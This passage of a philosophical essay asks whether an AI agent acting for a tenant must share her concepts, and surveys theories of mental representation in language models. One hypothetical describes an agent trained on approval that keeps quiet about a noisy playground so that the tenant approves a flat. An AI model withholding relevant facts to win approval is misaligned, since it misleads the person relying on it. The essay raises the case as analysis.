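|R|max is the size of the largest reward or penalty available at a single step. The discount factor γ sets how much a delayed reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward counts nine-tenths as much for each step of delay. The L1 gap adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities that T and T′ give to each possible next situation, so it is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 2 if T and T′ have no possible outcome in common. The formula uses the situation and action for which this gap is largest.

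With γ = 0.9 and |R|max = 1, the fraction is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. If Alice's picture never misplaces more than one percentage point of probability, the L1 gap is at most 0.02 and the limit on the loss is 1.8. Total discounted reward lies between −10 and 10, so two ways of behaving can differ by at most 20, and a loss of 1.8 is fairly small by comparison.

But Alice thinks that a door is locked when it isn't. If she pushed it, she would certainly end up in the passage under T and on the street under T′. The L1 gap is then 2, so the limit is 180, nine times the largest possible difference. With these values of γ and |R|max, the formula gives no information for any gap above 20/90, or about 0.22.

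So the formula doesn't exclude anything in the very case it is meant to illuminate. Rane and colleagues write that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch, but the formula shows only that the upper limit on the loss grows. If someone were completely wrong about a door she never needs, the gap would be 2 and there would be no loss. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved the theorem in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* for an expert and a learner whose environments actually differ, as when an autonomous car learns from demonstrations in a car with different technical characteristics. Alice and her observer are in the same city and differ only in what they think it is like. The evidence that observers do misread people like her has to come from the simulations and from people.

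Rane and colleagues showed 100 people replays of the walkers' paths and asked whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal she preferred. In three of the four scenarios, 98% or 99% of participants got the preference right. In the hardest, 70% did. Participants' answers correlated at 0.970 with those of the joint program and at 0.757 with those of the program that inferred only R. The reported p-values match what four data points would give, one for each scenario, so a single scenario could change either correlation a lot. The instructions also told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, so the study is stronger evidence that people can use this hint than that they would have thought of it unprompted.

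Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, studied whether current AI agents make this kind of allowance. In records of people working with coding agents, they judged about 47% of instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the underlying task, and found that the agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. In their example, a user sees an error about a missing module and asks the agent to reinstall a package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling it doesn't fix the error.

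They then built 390 test scenarios in which a request rests on a mistaken belief. When they told models to infer the user's beliefs and background and use both in the answer, most solutions improved, by 13.04 points on average for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.61 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen model was also the main automatic judge, so its own gain should be treated with some caution, though human experts agreed with its scores for solutions about 83% of the time. It seems models can often work out what a user has got wrong but don't reliably act on it unless told to.

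### Modelling a concept and thinking with it

None of this evidence requires an observer to share the person's picture. The observer who correctly reads Alice knows that the building is open. If he shared her picture, he would be as lost as she is and couldn't tell her about the passage. He needs his own picture and a model of hers.

Some recent robots track what a person believes about the world separately from what they themselves have recorded. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot has its own map of where objects are and an estimate of a person's map. If an object's positions on the two maps differ by more than a set distance, and the object matters for the task, the robot tells the person about it. In an example from *MindHelper* (2026), David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing until his mistake stops him from finding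 the apple, then fetches it from the fridge.

In these cases people are mostly wrong about facts, and someone who wrongly thinks a door is locked still has the concept of a locked door. But the distinction between modelling and sharing also applies to concepts. A historian of chemistry can reason about phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off, to work out which experiment an eighteenth-century chemist would try next. She has to understand the concept, but she doesn't use it to classify things herself.

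The model of Alice leaves out a harder case, in which the person and the program have different concepts. Although Rane and colleagues say that values depend on concepts, their R assigns numbers to situations on a list that the program and the person share. The person can be wrong about how one situation leads to another, but she can't care about a difference that the list doesn't contain. Suppose a client wants a kosher kitchen and her agent's data record only whether a flat has a kitchen. No numbers assigned to "kitchen" and "no kitchen" would describe what she wants.

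The case for shared concepts is strongest here, but it shows only that the agent must be able to draw the distinctions that matter to its client, which it may be able to do in different terms. If its data include the number of sinks and the layout of the cupboards, it could learn from her reactions which kitchens suit her, even without having her concept of what is kosher.

Such a substitute may fail in a situation nobody foresaw. Mara's agent could replace "quiet" with a decibel limit that applies between nine and four, and then find a flat where a neighbour practises the piano every morning, softly enough to stay under the limit. Most people who have tried to sleep next to a piano would know that this flat is unsuitable, because the listener keeps waiting for the next note. An agent with only the decibel limit would send Mara the contract. It could learn about pianos too, but the more such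 cases it handled correctly, the closer its model of her concept would come to the concept itself.

A representative's good results so far are also poor evidence that its substitute concept matches the person's. *GRAIL* (2026) describes a program that learns spatial concepts while playing video games. In the game Kangaroo, it scored reasonably well with a systematically wrong version of "left of the ladder", which it sometimes applied to a ladder on a different platform. Someone who saw only the score could have assumed that the program had learned the ordinary concept.

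### Infants, animals and ants

Guardians can test whether sharing concepts is necessary, because they act for people who have very few of the guardian's concepts. Suppose a court asks a guardian to decide whether a three-week-old baby should have heart surgery. The guardian has to use the concepts of surgery, a heart and next year, and the baby has none of them. It would be odd to conclude that she can't represent the baby. Similarly, a lawyer might ask a court to move a chimpanzee from a bare cage to a sanctuary. The chimpanzee's ignorance of courts doesn't prevent him from acting for it, whether he stands in for it or only supports it.

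The guardian and the lawyer both need a good model of the one they act for. The guardian should be able to tell a cry of pain from a cry of hunger, and the lawyer should know that constant rocking is a sign of distress in a chimpanzee. If the chimpanzee stops eating after the move, that counts against the lawyer's view of what was good for it.

These cases show that a representative can do without shared concepts, but they differ from Mara's in two ways. The guardian serves the baby's interest in the objective sense, and the baby has no opinion about surgery for the guardian to override. Mara has opinions about flats, so an agent that relied on its own concept of a good home whenever hers was different would be treating her as if she had none.

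The guardian and the lawyer also have more concepts than their principals, whereas people often worry that AI systems have fewer, or different ones. An eleven-year-old who interprets for her father at a bank can pass on "fixed rate" and "early repayment charge" without knowing what they mean, and he can still get his mortgage. But she can't settle the details herself if he asks her to. Unlike a messenger, a representative with discretion, such as Mara's agent, needs at least a working model of the concepts involved.

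In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer considers a representative whose concepts go far beyond its principal's. He imagines humans serving ants, as an analogy for superintelligent AI serving humans. The humans are aligned if they do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, rather than what humans think is good for ants. In one version, the humans may only take actions that ants could recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another version, a council tries to establish what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

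Conitzer doubts that the council's question has a meaningful answer, because ants would have to be different from what they are to understand such options. The council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then act on its own view of what is good for them, as a guardian does for a baby.

The ant analogy is less troubling for a principal who can learn. Suppose Mara's agent finds that the landlord would accept a break clause, which would let her end a two-year lease after one year. If she has never heard of one, the agent can explain it in two sentences and let her decide whether she wants it. Conitzer considers the reply that people can keep extending their understanding through language and culture. He finds it fairly plausible but sees no reason to be confident that people could eventually understand everything important. His doubt is reasonable for superintelligence,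 but a tenant can easily learn about leases, so an agent that goes beyond Mara's concepts without explaining itself has less excuse than the humans who serve the ants.

### Picking up concepts from words

An AI agent may also share more of Mara's concepts than its history suggests. It has never heard a tram or lost a night's sleep, but this might not matter if *social externalism* is right. On this view, which the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge developed in the 1970s, what a person's concept is about depends partly on what the associated word means in her community. Mara couldn't explain how a combi boiler works, but when she asks whether a flat has one, she is still asking about combi boilers, because she uses the word as heating engineers do and would accept their correction.

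One argument in the philosophy of mind is that this view also applies to chatbots that meet two conditions. First, the system must have internal states about things in the world as well as about words. Under this argument, a chatbot with a job such as medical triage counts as having such states, but a model trained only to predict the next word does not. Second, the system must be able to recombine what it represents. If it can represent that the bedroom is damp and the kitchen is cold, it must also be able to represent that the bedroom is cold and the kitchen is damp.

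A system that meets these conditions can get concepts from people in the ways that people get them from each other. It can defer to competent speakers by changing how it uses a word when they correct it. It can take the word to mean the same in its own output as in everyone else's. It can also rely on reports. Someone who can't recognise birdsong may still keep track of nightingales because his neighbour tells him whenever she hears one. In the same way, an internal state that becomes active when users report headaches will vary with headaches.

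A system may not need sensations to have the concept of a headache. People who have been blind from birth use colour words and understand much of what others say with them. There may be special concepts, of pain or of red, that only someone who has had the experience can possess. If so, a chatbot lacks those, but it could still have the ordinary concepts that people use to talk to each other about colours and aches.

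If this argument works, Mara's agent may well have had the concept *quiet* when it picked the flat by the school. It chose badly because its conception, the information it used with the concept, didn't connect quiet with the hours when Mara sleeps. So an agent can share a concept in this sense and still represent its principal badly.

Rane and colleagues want a different kind of sharing. In their 2024 paper they deny that using language is enough for mutual understanding, and appeal to a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. Nothing the linguist can observe determines whether the word refers to rabbits or, for example, to rabbit parts still attached to a rabbit. Rane and colleagues conclude that understanding has to rest on a shared conceptual structure. They disagree with the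 social externalists partly about what counts as sharing, since the externalists ask whether two concepts are about the same thing, while Rane and colleagues ask whether they are organised alike.

A representative benefits from having concepts organised like its principal's, because it will more often be right about the piano. It also benefits if its word "quiet" refers to the same thing as hers, because she can then correct it. When Mara says that a flat beside a school isn't quiet at ten in the morning, an agent that shares her concept learns something about that flat, while one that doesn't may only learn something about how she talks.

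### Concepts that no person has

A system may also sort things in a way that matches no human concept. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, call the result *alien content*. In their example, people in a town have started to die younger. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, court rulings and traffic logs, and finds a factor that links some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor might be an unknown disease, which would only need a name. But it might cut across categories such as disease and violence, so that no combination of existing words picks it out.

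Cappelen and Dever argue only that AI systems could have alien contents, and they describe two ways for people to deal with them. One is *bridging*, which means finding a human content that corresponds to the alien one. The two contents might be similar, as when two people attach slightly different senses to a name and still understand each other. Or they might partly overlap, as when a verbal description captures some of what a painting shows.

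When there is neither similarity nor overlap, Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for a content that plays the same role. For example, "ouch" expresses pain while "I am in pain" reports it, so their contents differ, but a listener who takes one for the other will understand well enough. For an AI system, this would mean asking what one of its states does, such as guiding certain actions, and finding a human content with a comparable role.

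*Integration* means acquiring the alien content. Suppose that Mara's agent, after training on thousands of tenancies, sorts streets by a feature that predicts very well whether night workers sleep there. No tenant has a word for this feature, so Mara calls such streets "glim". With *semantic deference*, "glim" means "has the feature that the agent picks out when it gives a high score". With *metasemantic deference*, the agent's use determines which feature "glim" means, but the agent is not part of that meaning.

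Semantic and metasemantic deference can lead to different answers when Mara asks whether a street would still have been glim if the developer had trained the agent to pick out something else. Under semantic deference it might not have been, but under metasemantic deference it would, because the street itself would have been the same.

Cappelen and Dever consider semantic deference too easy, since anyone can stipulate that a new word means whatever a certain line of Greek means without knowing what the line means. Metasemantic deference would put the content into people's own language, but it may not be possible with an AI system. Deferring to someone may involve thinking that they know more about the subject, and an AI system may not know anything in the relevant sense. It is also unclear whether a practice that passes meanings between people can pass them from a machine to a person.

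Mara might not care, as long as she sleeps. She already lets a laboratory tell her whether her iron is low. But if she relies only on semantic deference, using the word "glim" without grasping what it means, she can't check what the agent tells her about streets or point out an exception, and the agent could justify any flat by saying "it's a glim street". An agent can therefore use a concept Mara lacks to find her a flat, but to explain its choice to her and take correction, it needs some way to connect that concept to ones she has.

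### A rule against harm

Cappelen and Dever apply their account to Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, letting one come to harm. They claim that implementing exactly this law requires shared content. If a system has no concept of injury or harm, they write, "we won't be able to tell it what to do".

The claim about exactness is close to true by definition, since a system can't contain a rule about harm if nothing in it is about harm. People can still tell such a system what to do. A lift door has no concept of injury, but its designers made it reopen when its edge presses against something, such as a person's arm, and in a lift doorway that rule matches harm closely enough. Engineers can list most of the ways a lift door might hurt someone, but nobody can do the same for a general assistant. So the lack of a concept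 matters most for a system that has to deal with cases its designers haven't thought of.

People could also ask the system to defer to them, which would be semantic deference in the opposite direction. For example, they could tell it to "do nothing that has the feature people pick out with the word 'harm'." A system could follow this instruction with some grasp of people and words but no concept of harm. Its access to the content would be thin, but could be enough for it to ask when a case is doubtful. And if the social externalist argument is sound, a system that uses the word "harm" and accepts correction may already have the concept.

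Cappelen and Dever reply that alien content doesn't mean giving up on the First Law. People can look for a concept in the system that is suitably related to harm, by checking whether facts about human flourishing determine its content. They can also consider what role the distinction between flourishing and other lives plays for them. This seems a sensible way to find candidates, but it doesn't establish how closely a candidate matches the concept of harm. Suppose hospital admissions and deaths determine the content of the system's concept. Those are facts about human flourishing, but someone can be lonely for ten years without being hospitalized or dying, and the system's concept would miss that harm.

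Even a representative that shared a person's concepts exactly could disagree with that person about how to apply them. Two people can have the same concept of harm and disagree about whether a boxing match harms a willing boxer. Anyone who gives a system Asimov's First Law will have to add examples and decisions about hard cases, even if the system has exactly the human concept of harm.

### How alien could the content be?

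In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund points out that Cappelen and Dever's examples are of very different kinds. Some involve only strange predicates, like Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before a certain future time, or blue and not observed before it. A language might instead build its sentences from something other than names and predicates, or its sentences might have no truth conditions and work, for example, as constraints on probabilities. Eklund uses "alien" only for these differences in structure, so predicates like "grue" aren't enough to make a language alien. He believes alien languages are possible, mainly because he finds the arguments against them unconvincing.

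Eklund also warns against judging a language by its appearance. The sentence "Socrates Plato" looks alien, but by convention it could mean that Socrates is identical to Plato, which is an ordinary thing to say. Familiar English sentences could also conceal an unfamiliar structure. If Noam Chomsky is right that people learn language with the help of innate structures specific to language, a system that has only general learning mechanisms might develop a language with a different structure. Eklund treats this as speculation, and sees no reason why such a system couldn't learn a human language with its usual structure. An alien language is therefore more likely to be found in a code that agents had developed among themselves than in an agent's English letter to a landlord.

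Eklund sets grue-like predicates aside, but they may be the more serious problem for a representative. Suppose that Mara wants a quiet flat, and her agent looks for flats that are either quiet and listed before January, or cheap and listed later. Until January, every flat it picks will suit her, and its record will match that of an agent that shares her concept of quiet. From 1 January, it will pick new listings that are cheap, even if they are noisy, while the other agent will still pick quiet ones.

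Eklund's "representation issue" is whether a system's symbols represent anything at all, which has to be settled before asking how alien their content is. We can easily pair a set of structured items with ways the world could be, but the pairing alone may not make the items represent those things. The same doubt applies to the agent's score for glim streets. The score varies with how well night workers sleep in a street, but that may not make it represent their sleep. The number of blackout blinds in the street's windows may also vary with how well they sleep, without representing it.

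## What makes an internal state represent something?

Philosophers disagree about what an internal state needs, beyond varying with something, to represent that thing. Some think it depends on the state's history, some on its structure or its role in the system, and some think that only the behaviour of the whole system matters.

Mara's agent lets us compare their answers. Suppose engineers find a state inside it, S, that is active when the agent reads some listings and inactive when it reads others. Out of 100 flats, S is active for 50. Mara approves of 45 of those and could sleep during the day in 40. Of the 50 flats for which S is inactive, she approves of 5 and could sleep during the day in 10. Does S represent whether she approves of a flat, whether she could sleep there during the day, something else, or nothing?

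### Carrying information

On the simplest account, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, in the way that smoke carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition of carrying information. A state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. Mara turns down 5 of the 50 flats and couldn't sleep in 10 of them, so in this sense S doesn't carry information about whether she turns a flat down or whether she could sleep in it.

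Other theorists require only that a state raise the probability of what it carries information about. Mara approves of half of the 100 flats and could sleep in half of them. When S is active, the chance that she approves rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance that she could sleep there rises from 50% to 80%. By this standard, S carries information about both.

The rule that S represents whichever condition it indicates most reliably seems to pick out approval, but it can pick out other conditions instead. Suppose the five flats she turned down were all quiet by day. Then each of the 50 flats is one she either approves of or could sleep in, so S indicates this either-or condition more reliably than it indicates approval. S indicates the wording of the listings just as reliably, because certain words always switch it on. And if S represents something it indicates perfectly, it is never wrong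 when active.

Mara loved the flat beside the school for its balcony, but she can't sleep there. If S was active for that flat, it was right if it represents her approval but wrong if it represents whether she can sleep there. S is right about one and wrong about the other for between 5 and 15 of the 50 flats, depending on how the two groups overlap. Counting more flats would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show which of these cases are errors. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, describes these two problems, which philosophers call the disjunction problem and the problem of error, as serious difficulties for any attempt to explain content by natural causes and functions.

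Dretske's own solution was to use a learning period to determine what a state represents. The state has to carry the information perfectly by the end of that period, but it can make mistakes afterwards. This helps only if the learning period distinguishes between the things the state might represent. If Mara both liked and could sleep in every flat that switched S on in the first week, that week doesn't determine whether S represents her approval or her sleep.

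Jerry Fodor looked instead at which causal links depend on others. A zebra makes a zoo visitor think *zebra*, and so does a mule painted with stripes. But painted mules have this effect only because zebras do, so the thought is about zebras, and it is an error when a mule causes it. The same test has the unwelcome result that S would be about words. S responds to flats that Mara likes only because it responds to words such as "peaceful" in their listings, and it would still respond to those words if her tastes changed.

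Much of the evidence about language models shows that they carry information. Researchers train a *probe*, a small separate program, to predict some fact from a model's activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or describing the board. Probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a probe might compute the board itself. If the activations recorded only the moves, a probe that had learned the rules during its own training could reconstruct a board that the model never represented.

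### Having the function of carrying information

*Teleosemantics*, which Ruth Millikan did much to develop, holds that a state represents something if it has the function of carrying information about it. The state misrepresents when it fails to perform that function. It can fail and still have the function, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump any. On most versions of the account, functions come from history, so hearts are for pumping because pumping helped earlier animals survive and have offspring. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), an abstract for a conference talk, describes wide agreement among philosophers of cognitive science on this combination of information and function, though not on the details.

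Theories of representation disagree about cases like the frog, which snaps its tongue at small black things that fly past. On Nicholas Shea's theory, which Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the frog's task is to catch flies, or at least food, since the habit lasted only because it brought in food. A frog that swallows a lead pellet has therefore failed at its task. Millikan reaches a similar result by asking what the parts of the animal that use the state need, and a frog's stomach needs food, not black specks. But Karen Neander held that the corresponding states in toads represent small, dark, moving objects, because evolution selected them for responding to those. For her, a toad that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly but was unlucky that it wasn't food.

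Approval and sleep raise the same difficulty. Suppose the developer adjusted the agent after every recommendation according to whether the tenant clicked "approve". How she slept afterwards did not affect the agent. S therefore seems to have the function of indicating approval, and its response to the flat beside the school was correct. If the developer had instead asked tenants a month later how they were sleeping and adjusted the agent to their answers, S could have acquired the function of indicating where they would sleep, and its response to the same flat would have been an error.

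Someone could object that the developer cared about clicks only as a sign that tenants had found a good home, much as black specks matter to a frog only as a sign of food. Whether the training or the developer's purpose determines what S is for is itself disputed. But teleosemantics at least gives the two sides something to investigate, which the percentages did not.

It is also uncertain whether training is the right kind of history. Goldstein and Levinstein think it is, because training keeps the settings that reduce a model's errors, as natural selection keeps the traits that help animals reproduce. Mutations are random, while training pushes the settings towards lower error, but they don't see why this difference should matter to a theory of function. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks* raises doubts. One is that it is unclear whether training counts as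 the kind of learning that can give a state a representational function. Another is that models learn from texts and photos that people have made, so their states may represent only human representations of the world. S, for instance, might be about how letting agents describe flats.

An indirect link does not by itself prevent a state from representing something. Goldstein and Levinstein borrow an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe, in which a barometer reading represents a coming storm although neither causes the other. A drop in air pressure causes both. Mara's doctor, too, knows how she sleeps only from what she tells him. But suppose that every listing in the training data wrongly called flats near schools peaceful, and that nobody checked. Training would have favoured states that matched the listings over states that matched the flats. So whether S is about flats depends partly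 on whether anything in its history would have corrected it when the listings were wrong.

### Representing something for us

Müller argues that the states of AI systems represent things only for people, using the example of a "Weather Rock" that hangs from a tree at a club in Australia. A sign beside it explains that when the rock is wet it is raining, and when it is swinging it is windy. Any rock in the rain carries information about the weather, but this one represents the weather because people use it that way. The bent metal strip in a thermostat likewise represents temperature because someone put it there to measure temperature. In Müller's view, the same is true of a program's "plans" and "intentions", which are states of the program that people call plans and intentions.

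Müller's argument is a good warning against trusting labels, since a programmer can call a variable "tenant wellbeing" without making it about anyone's wellbeing. But the argument is weaker against trained networks than against the programs he was mainly discussing, whose symbols programmers chose and named. *Making AI Intelligible*, a book by Cappelen and Dever (2021), illustrates the difference with a story in which a bank's AI system gives Lucie a credit score of 550. The bank uses the score to refuse her a mortgage, so the score represents something for the bank. Lucie then points to another number, 13,483, which one unit in the middle of the network produced, and asks what it means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself and that only the network as a whole assesses her.

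Nobody at the bank uses the number 13,483, so it doesn't represent anything for anybody there. If it represents something, that must be because of what it does inside the network. S is like this number in that no programmer put it into the agent, and the engineers found it only because they went looking. So if S represents anything, it does so without anyone treating it as a representation.

Müller leaves open whether S represents something. He allows that a state might represent because of a function it has independently of what people use it for, but he doesn't try to settle whether any state has such a function. If none does, the states of a frog's brain and of Mara's lack one too, and he accepts that philosophers would then have to stop using mental representation to explain words and maps. A sceptic who wants to deny content to machines but not to frogs needs to explain why evolution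 can provide these functions and training can't.

### Sharing a structure

A map of a railway represents the line partly because the order of the dots matches the order of the stations. Structural accounts apply this idea to the mind. As Williams explains them, they require a way of pairing internal states with things outside so that the relations among the states preserve the relations among the things. The two sets of relations need not be of the same kind. In a rat's brain, for example, each *place cell* is most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places have strong connections with each other, so strength of connection corresponds to nearness. On several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find a short path without the rat having to move.

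In a language model, the internal side of the match consists of patterns of activation. Researchers treat these patterns as points in a space with one dimension for each unit, and the relations are the distances and directions between the points. Abdou and colleagues (2021), whose study Williams discusses, gave three models colour words such as "violet" and "turquoise". They compared the distances between the resulting points with the distances between the colours in a standard colour space, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in the activations of Llama-2 models along which events lay roughly in order of date, and similar directions for the positions of places.

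Matches of this kind are easy to find, because a theorist with enough freedom to choose the pairing can match almost any structure to almost anything. Suppose Mara's agent gives five flats the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and these values put the flats in order of how quiet they are by day. For any five people of different ages, one of the 120 ways to pair them with the values puts them in order of age. The values therefore match the people's ages as well as they match the quietness of the flats. Insisting that the values be paired with flats doesn't help, because the account has to explain what the values stand for.

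Even a match that isn't a coincidence may be a by-product. People use "turquoise" in much the same sentences as "blue" and in rather different ones from "olive". These patterns of use match the colours, so the activations of a model that relied entirely on the patterns would match the colours too. Williams, like most defenders of structural accounts, therefore requires the system to *exploit* the match. This requirement has two parts.

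One part is *causal sensitivity*, which means that the relations between the internal states must affect what the system does. Shea imagines neurons that differ slightly in hue. Their hues might match something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to differences in hue, so the match doesn't affect what the brain does. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found signs that some relations inside language models do have effects. When a model was about to answer "Poland", adding a list of numbers to its activations changed the answer to "Warsaw". The same addition changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". The addition had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams calls his own account of the mechanism somewhat speculative.

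The other part is *success relevance*, which requires that how well the system performs its task depend on how closely the structures match. The distances between points in a frog's brain might happen to match those between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but that would not help the frog catch anything. Whether a language model meets this requirement depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people will write next.

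Chen and colleagues (2023) ran something close to the right experiment. They found directions in two models' activations that seemed to encode latitude and longitude, then pushed the activations for a city such as Tokyo away from the values that matched its real position. The models became much worse at completing sentences about which country a city is in. Pushing the activations towards the right values helped only a little. Williams thinks the researchers should have measured success by how probable the answers were rather than whether they were true, because the models had learned only to predict text. He also objects that they never compared how well the activations matched real geography with how well they matched patterns in text.

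The comparison he proposes would use cases where the two matches differ. For example, writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. If strengthening the match with real capitals helped a model more than strengthening the match with such word pairs, that would be evidence that the model exploits a structure in the world. He concludes that until someone makes this comparison, it is only a live possibility that models confined to text represent things beyond it.

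Mara's agent is a somewhat better candidate for structural representation than the models Williams considers, because its task extends beyond text. It books viewings and sends offers, and its choices can leave someone sleeping beside a playground. So its success can depend on how closely its ranking of flats matches how quiet they are by day. Experiments would have to test whether its success does depend on this, and the experimenter must first decide whether success means winning Mara's approval or letting her sleep. The structural account therefore relies on some view of what the system's task is. S by itself also has hardly any structure to match, because it is either active or inactive.

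### Doing the work of a stand-in

When a visitor presses a doorbell, current flows through a wire and rings the bell. The current is a reliable sign of visitors, and the builder installed the wire so that visitors could ring the bell. Yet we can understand how the doorbell works without saying that the wire represents visitors. William Ramsey argues in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that many of the "representations" in cognitive science have no better claim to the name than this wire. He holds that anyone who calls a state a representation must show that it functions as one, which takes more than responding to one thing and causing another.

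A map can stand in for the countryside while a walker plans her route. She can try out two routes on it, find that one ends at a river with no bridge, and take the other. She arrives because the map is like the countryside in the ways that matter. A structure that a system exploits can likewise stand in for the thing it resembles, which is one reason structural accounts of representation are popular.

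S, as the engineers have described it so far, is more like the doorbell wire. Certain words switch it on, and it leads the agent to book a viewing. A sceptic will conclude that once the engineers know what S detects and what it causes, they have the whole explanation, and that saying S represents something about Mara's sleep adds nothing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took a similar view of his own machines in the early 1990s. According to Müller, he thought the most one could say was that one process passed a number to another.

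The sceptic may well be right about S, but not about everything such machines contain. One of Brooks's robots, Allen, avoided hitting things by treating each sonar echo as a force pushing it away, which makes its sonar a detector with an effect. Another, Toto, built a network of connected points as it wandered, and Brooks himself said that Toto had a map and a sense of where it was on it. Müller doesn't think either robot had representations of its own. By Ramsey's standard, though, the two are quite different, because Toto's network could stand in for the building.

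Suppose that Mara's agent also has a set of states laid out like her day, with sleep from nine in the morning until four. When the agent considers the flat beside the school, it runs through this day, reaches the school's morning break at half past ten and rejects the flat. If Mara moves to day shifts and nobody tells the agent, it will go on rejecting flats that would now suit her. An engineer who knows only the causes inside the agent can predict every rejection. But to explain why the rejections used to help Mara and now don't, the engineer has to compare the states with Mara's actual day, which they no longer match.

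The sceptic can reply that the engineer could make this comparison without mentioning content, by saying that the states once corresponded to Mara's hours and no longer do. That is true, but on the structural and teleosemantic accounts, content consists mostly of a correspondence that the system relies on for its task and that can fail. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether to use the word "content".

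Othello-GPT partly meets Ramsey's demand. When Li and colleagues changed the model's activations so that they indicated a different colour for a square, its predictions of legal moves changed too, so the model was using the information the probes had found. But other researchers have suggested that the model works out moves from the board using thousands of separate rules, each fitting one kind of situation. That would be closer to a large set of automatic responses than to a person studying the board.

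Goldstein and Levinstein also describe research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that offers a better example of a stand-in. Before writing a line of verse, the model activates features for words that could rhyme at the end, then writes towards one of them. These features partly stand in for a word the model hasn't written yet.

### Five conditions on language models

Instead of choosing between the accounts, Goldstein and Levinstein take a condition from each and ask whether language models meet it. Their conditions are that a model's internal states:

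- carry information about the world;
- have effects on what the model does;
- have these effects in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, as Fodor required;
- share the structure of what they represent;
- come from some process of selection.

They argue that language models meet all five. Othello-GPT is their main example for the conditions on information and effects. For structure, they cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), who showed GPT-3 grids of zeros with a single 1 and asked which direction the 1 was in. After seeing only examples to the north and east, it could answer questions about the south and west. The model seems to have learned how the four directions relate to each other before the examples linked them to grids.

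The evidence on reasoning is more mixed. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 is 2. At first it memorised its examples and did badly on new ones. Later it learned a general method that treats the numbers as positions on a circle, and it began to get new sums right. But researchers have found models that learn that A is B and can't say that B is A, and in 2024 GPT-4o failed slightly altered versions of a well-known logic puzzle about a birthday. Musker and Pavlick (2023) showed that GPT-4 judges whether something is a mop in much the same way as people do, giving more weight to its physical form than to what its maker intended. They declined to conclude that GPT-4 has a causal model of mops, because they had seen only its answers.

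Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge the failures and accept that systems can meet the conditions to different degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly. They claim that language models meet them to a much higher degree, which is convincing for the models and states that researchers have studied most closely. The claim would be stronger if more of the evidence concerned the same states. The work on mops covered only answers, and the work on clock arithmetic used a network that does nothing else, so neither adds much to the case that a particular state in a chatbot meets all five conditions.

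The survey is also better at showing that models represent something than at showing what they represent, a question Goldstein and Levinstein leave open. Suppose S carries information about the flats, affects the agent's choices in sensible ways, belongs to a larger structure that matches the housing market, and arose through training. S would do well on all five conditions but could still represent either Mara's approval or her sleep.

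### Making sense of behaviour

*Interpretationists* such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain its complex behaviour, whatever it has inside. They therefore think it is a mistake to begin by looking for the content of S. On this view, beliefs and desires also depend on each other. Robert Stalnaker defined a desire as a disposition to act in ways that would bring something about if one's beliefs were true, and a belief as a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. So an interpretationist can't decide what Mara's agent believes without also deciding what it wants.

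Suppose the agent avoids flats near schools, asks landlords which way the bedroom faces, and stops checking for daytime noise when Mara moves to day shifts. An interpretationist could say that the agent wants Mara to sleep and believed she slept by day until her shifts changed. The interpretationist could look at a wider range of behaviour to tell whether the agent wants Mara to sleep or only wants her approval. If Mara loves a flat for its balcony, an agent that wants her to sleep will mention the nearby playground, while one that wants only her approval may keep quiet.

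But if Mara never wants a noisy flat, both interpretations fit everything the agent does. The interpretationist then has to appeal to what the agent would have done if she had, or accept that there is no fact about which interpretation is correct. That may not matter for a thermostat, but it matters more for an agent that represents Mara, because she relies on it in situations that haven't come up yet.

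Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models have internal representations, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. Some behaviour suggests that they do. In experiments with the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses, an earlier version of ChatGPT made more generous offers after it had played the other role. Coding agents now break a large task into parts, write and test programs over many steps, and revise their plans when something fails.

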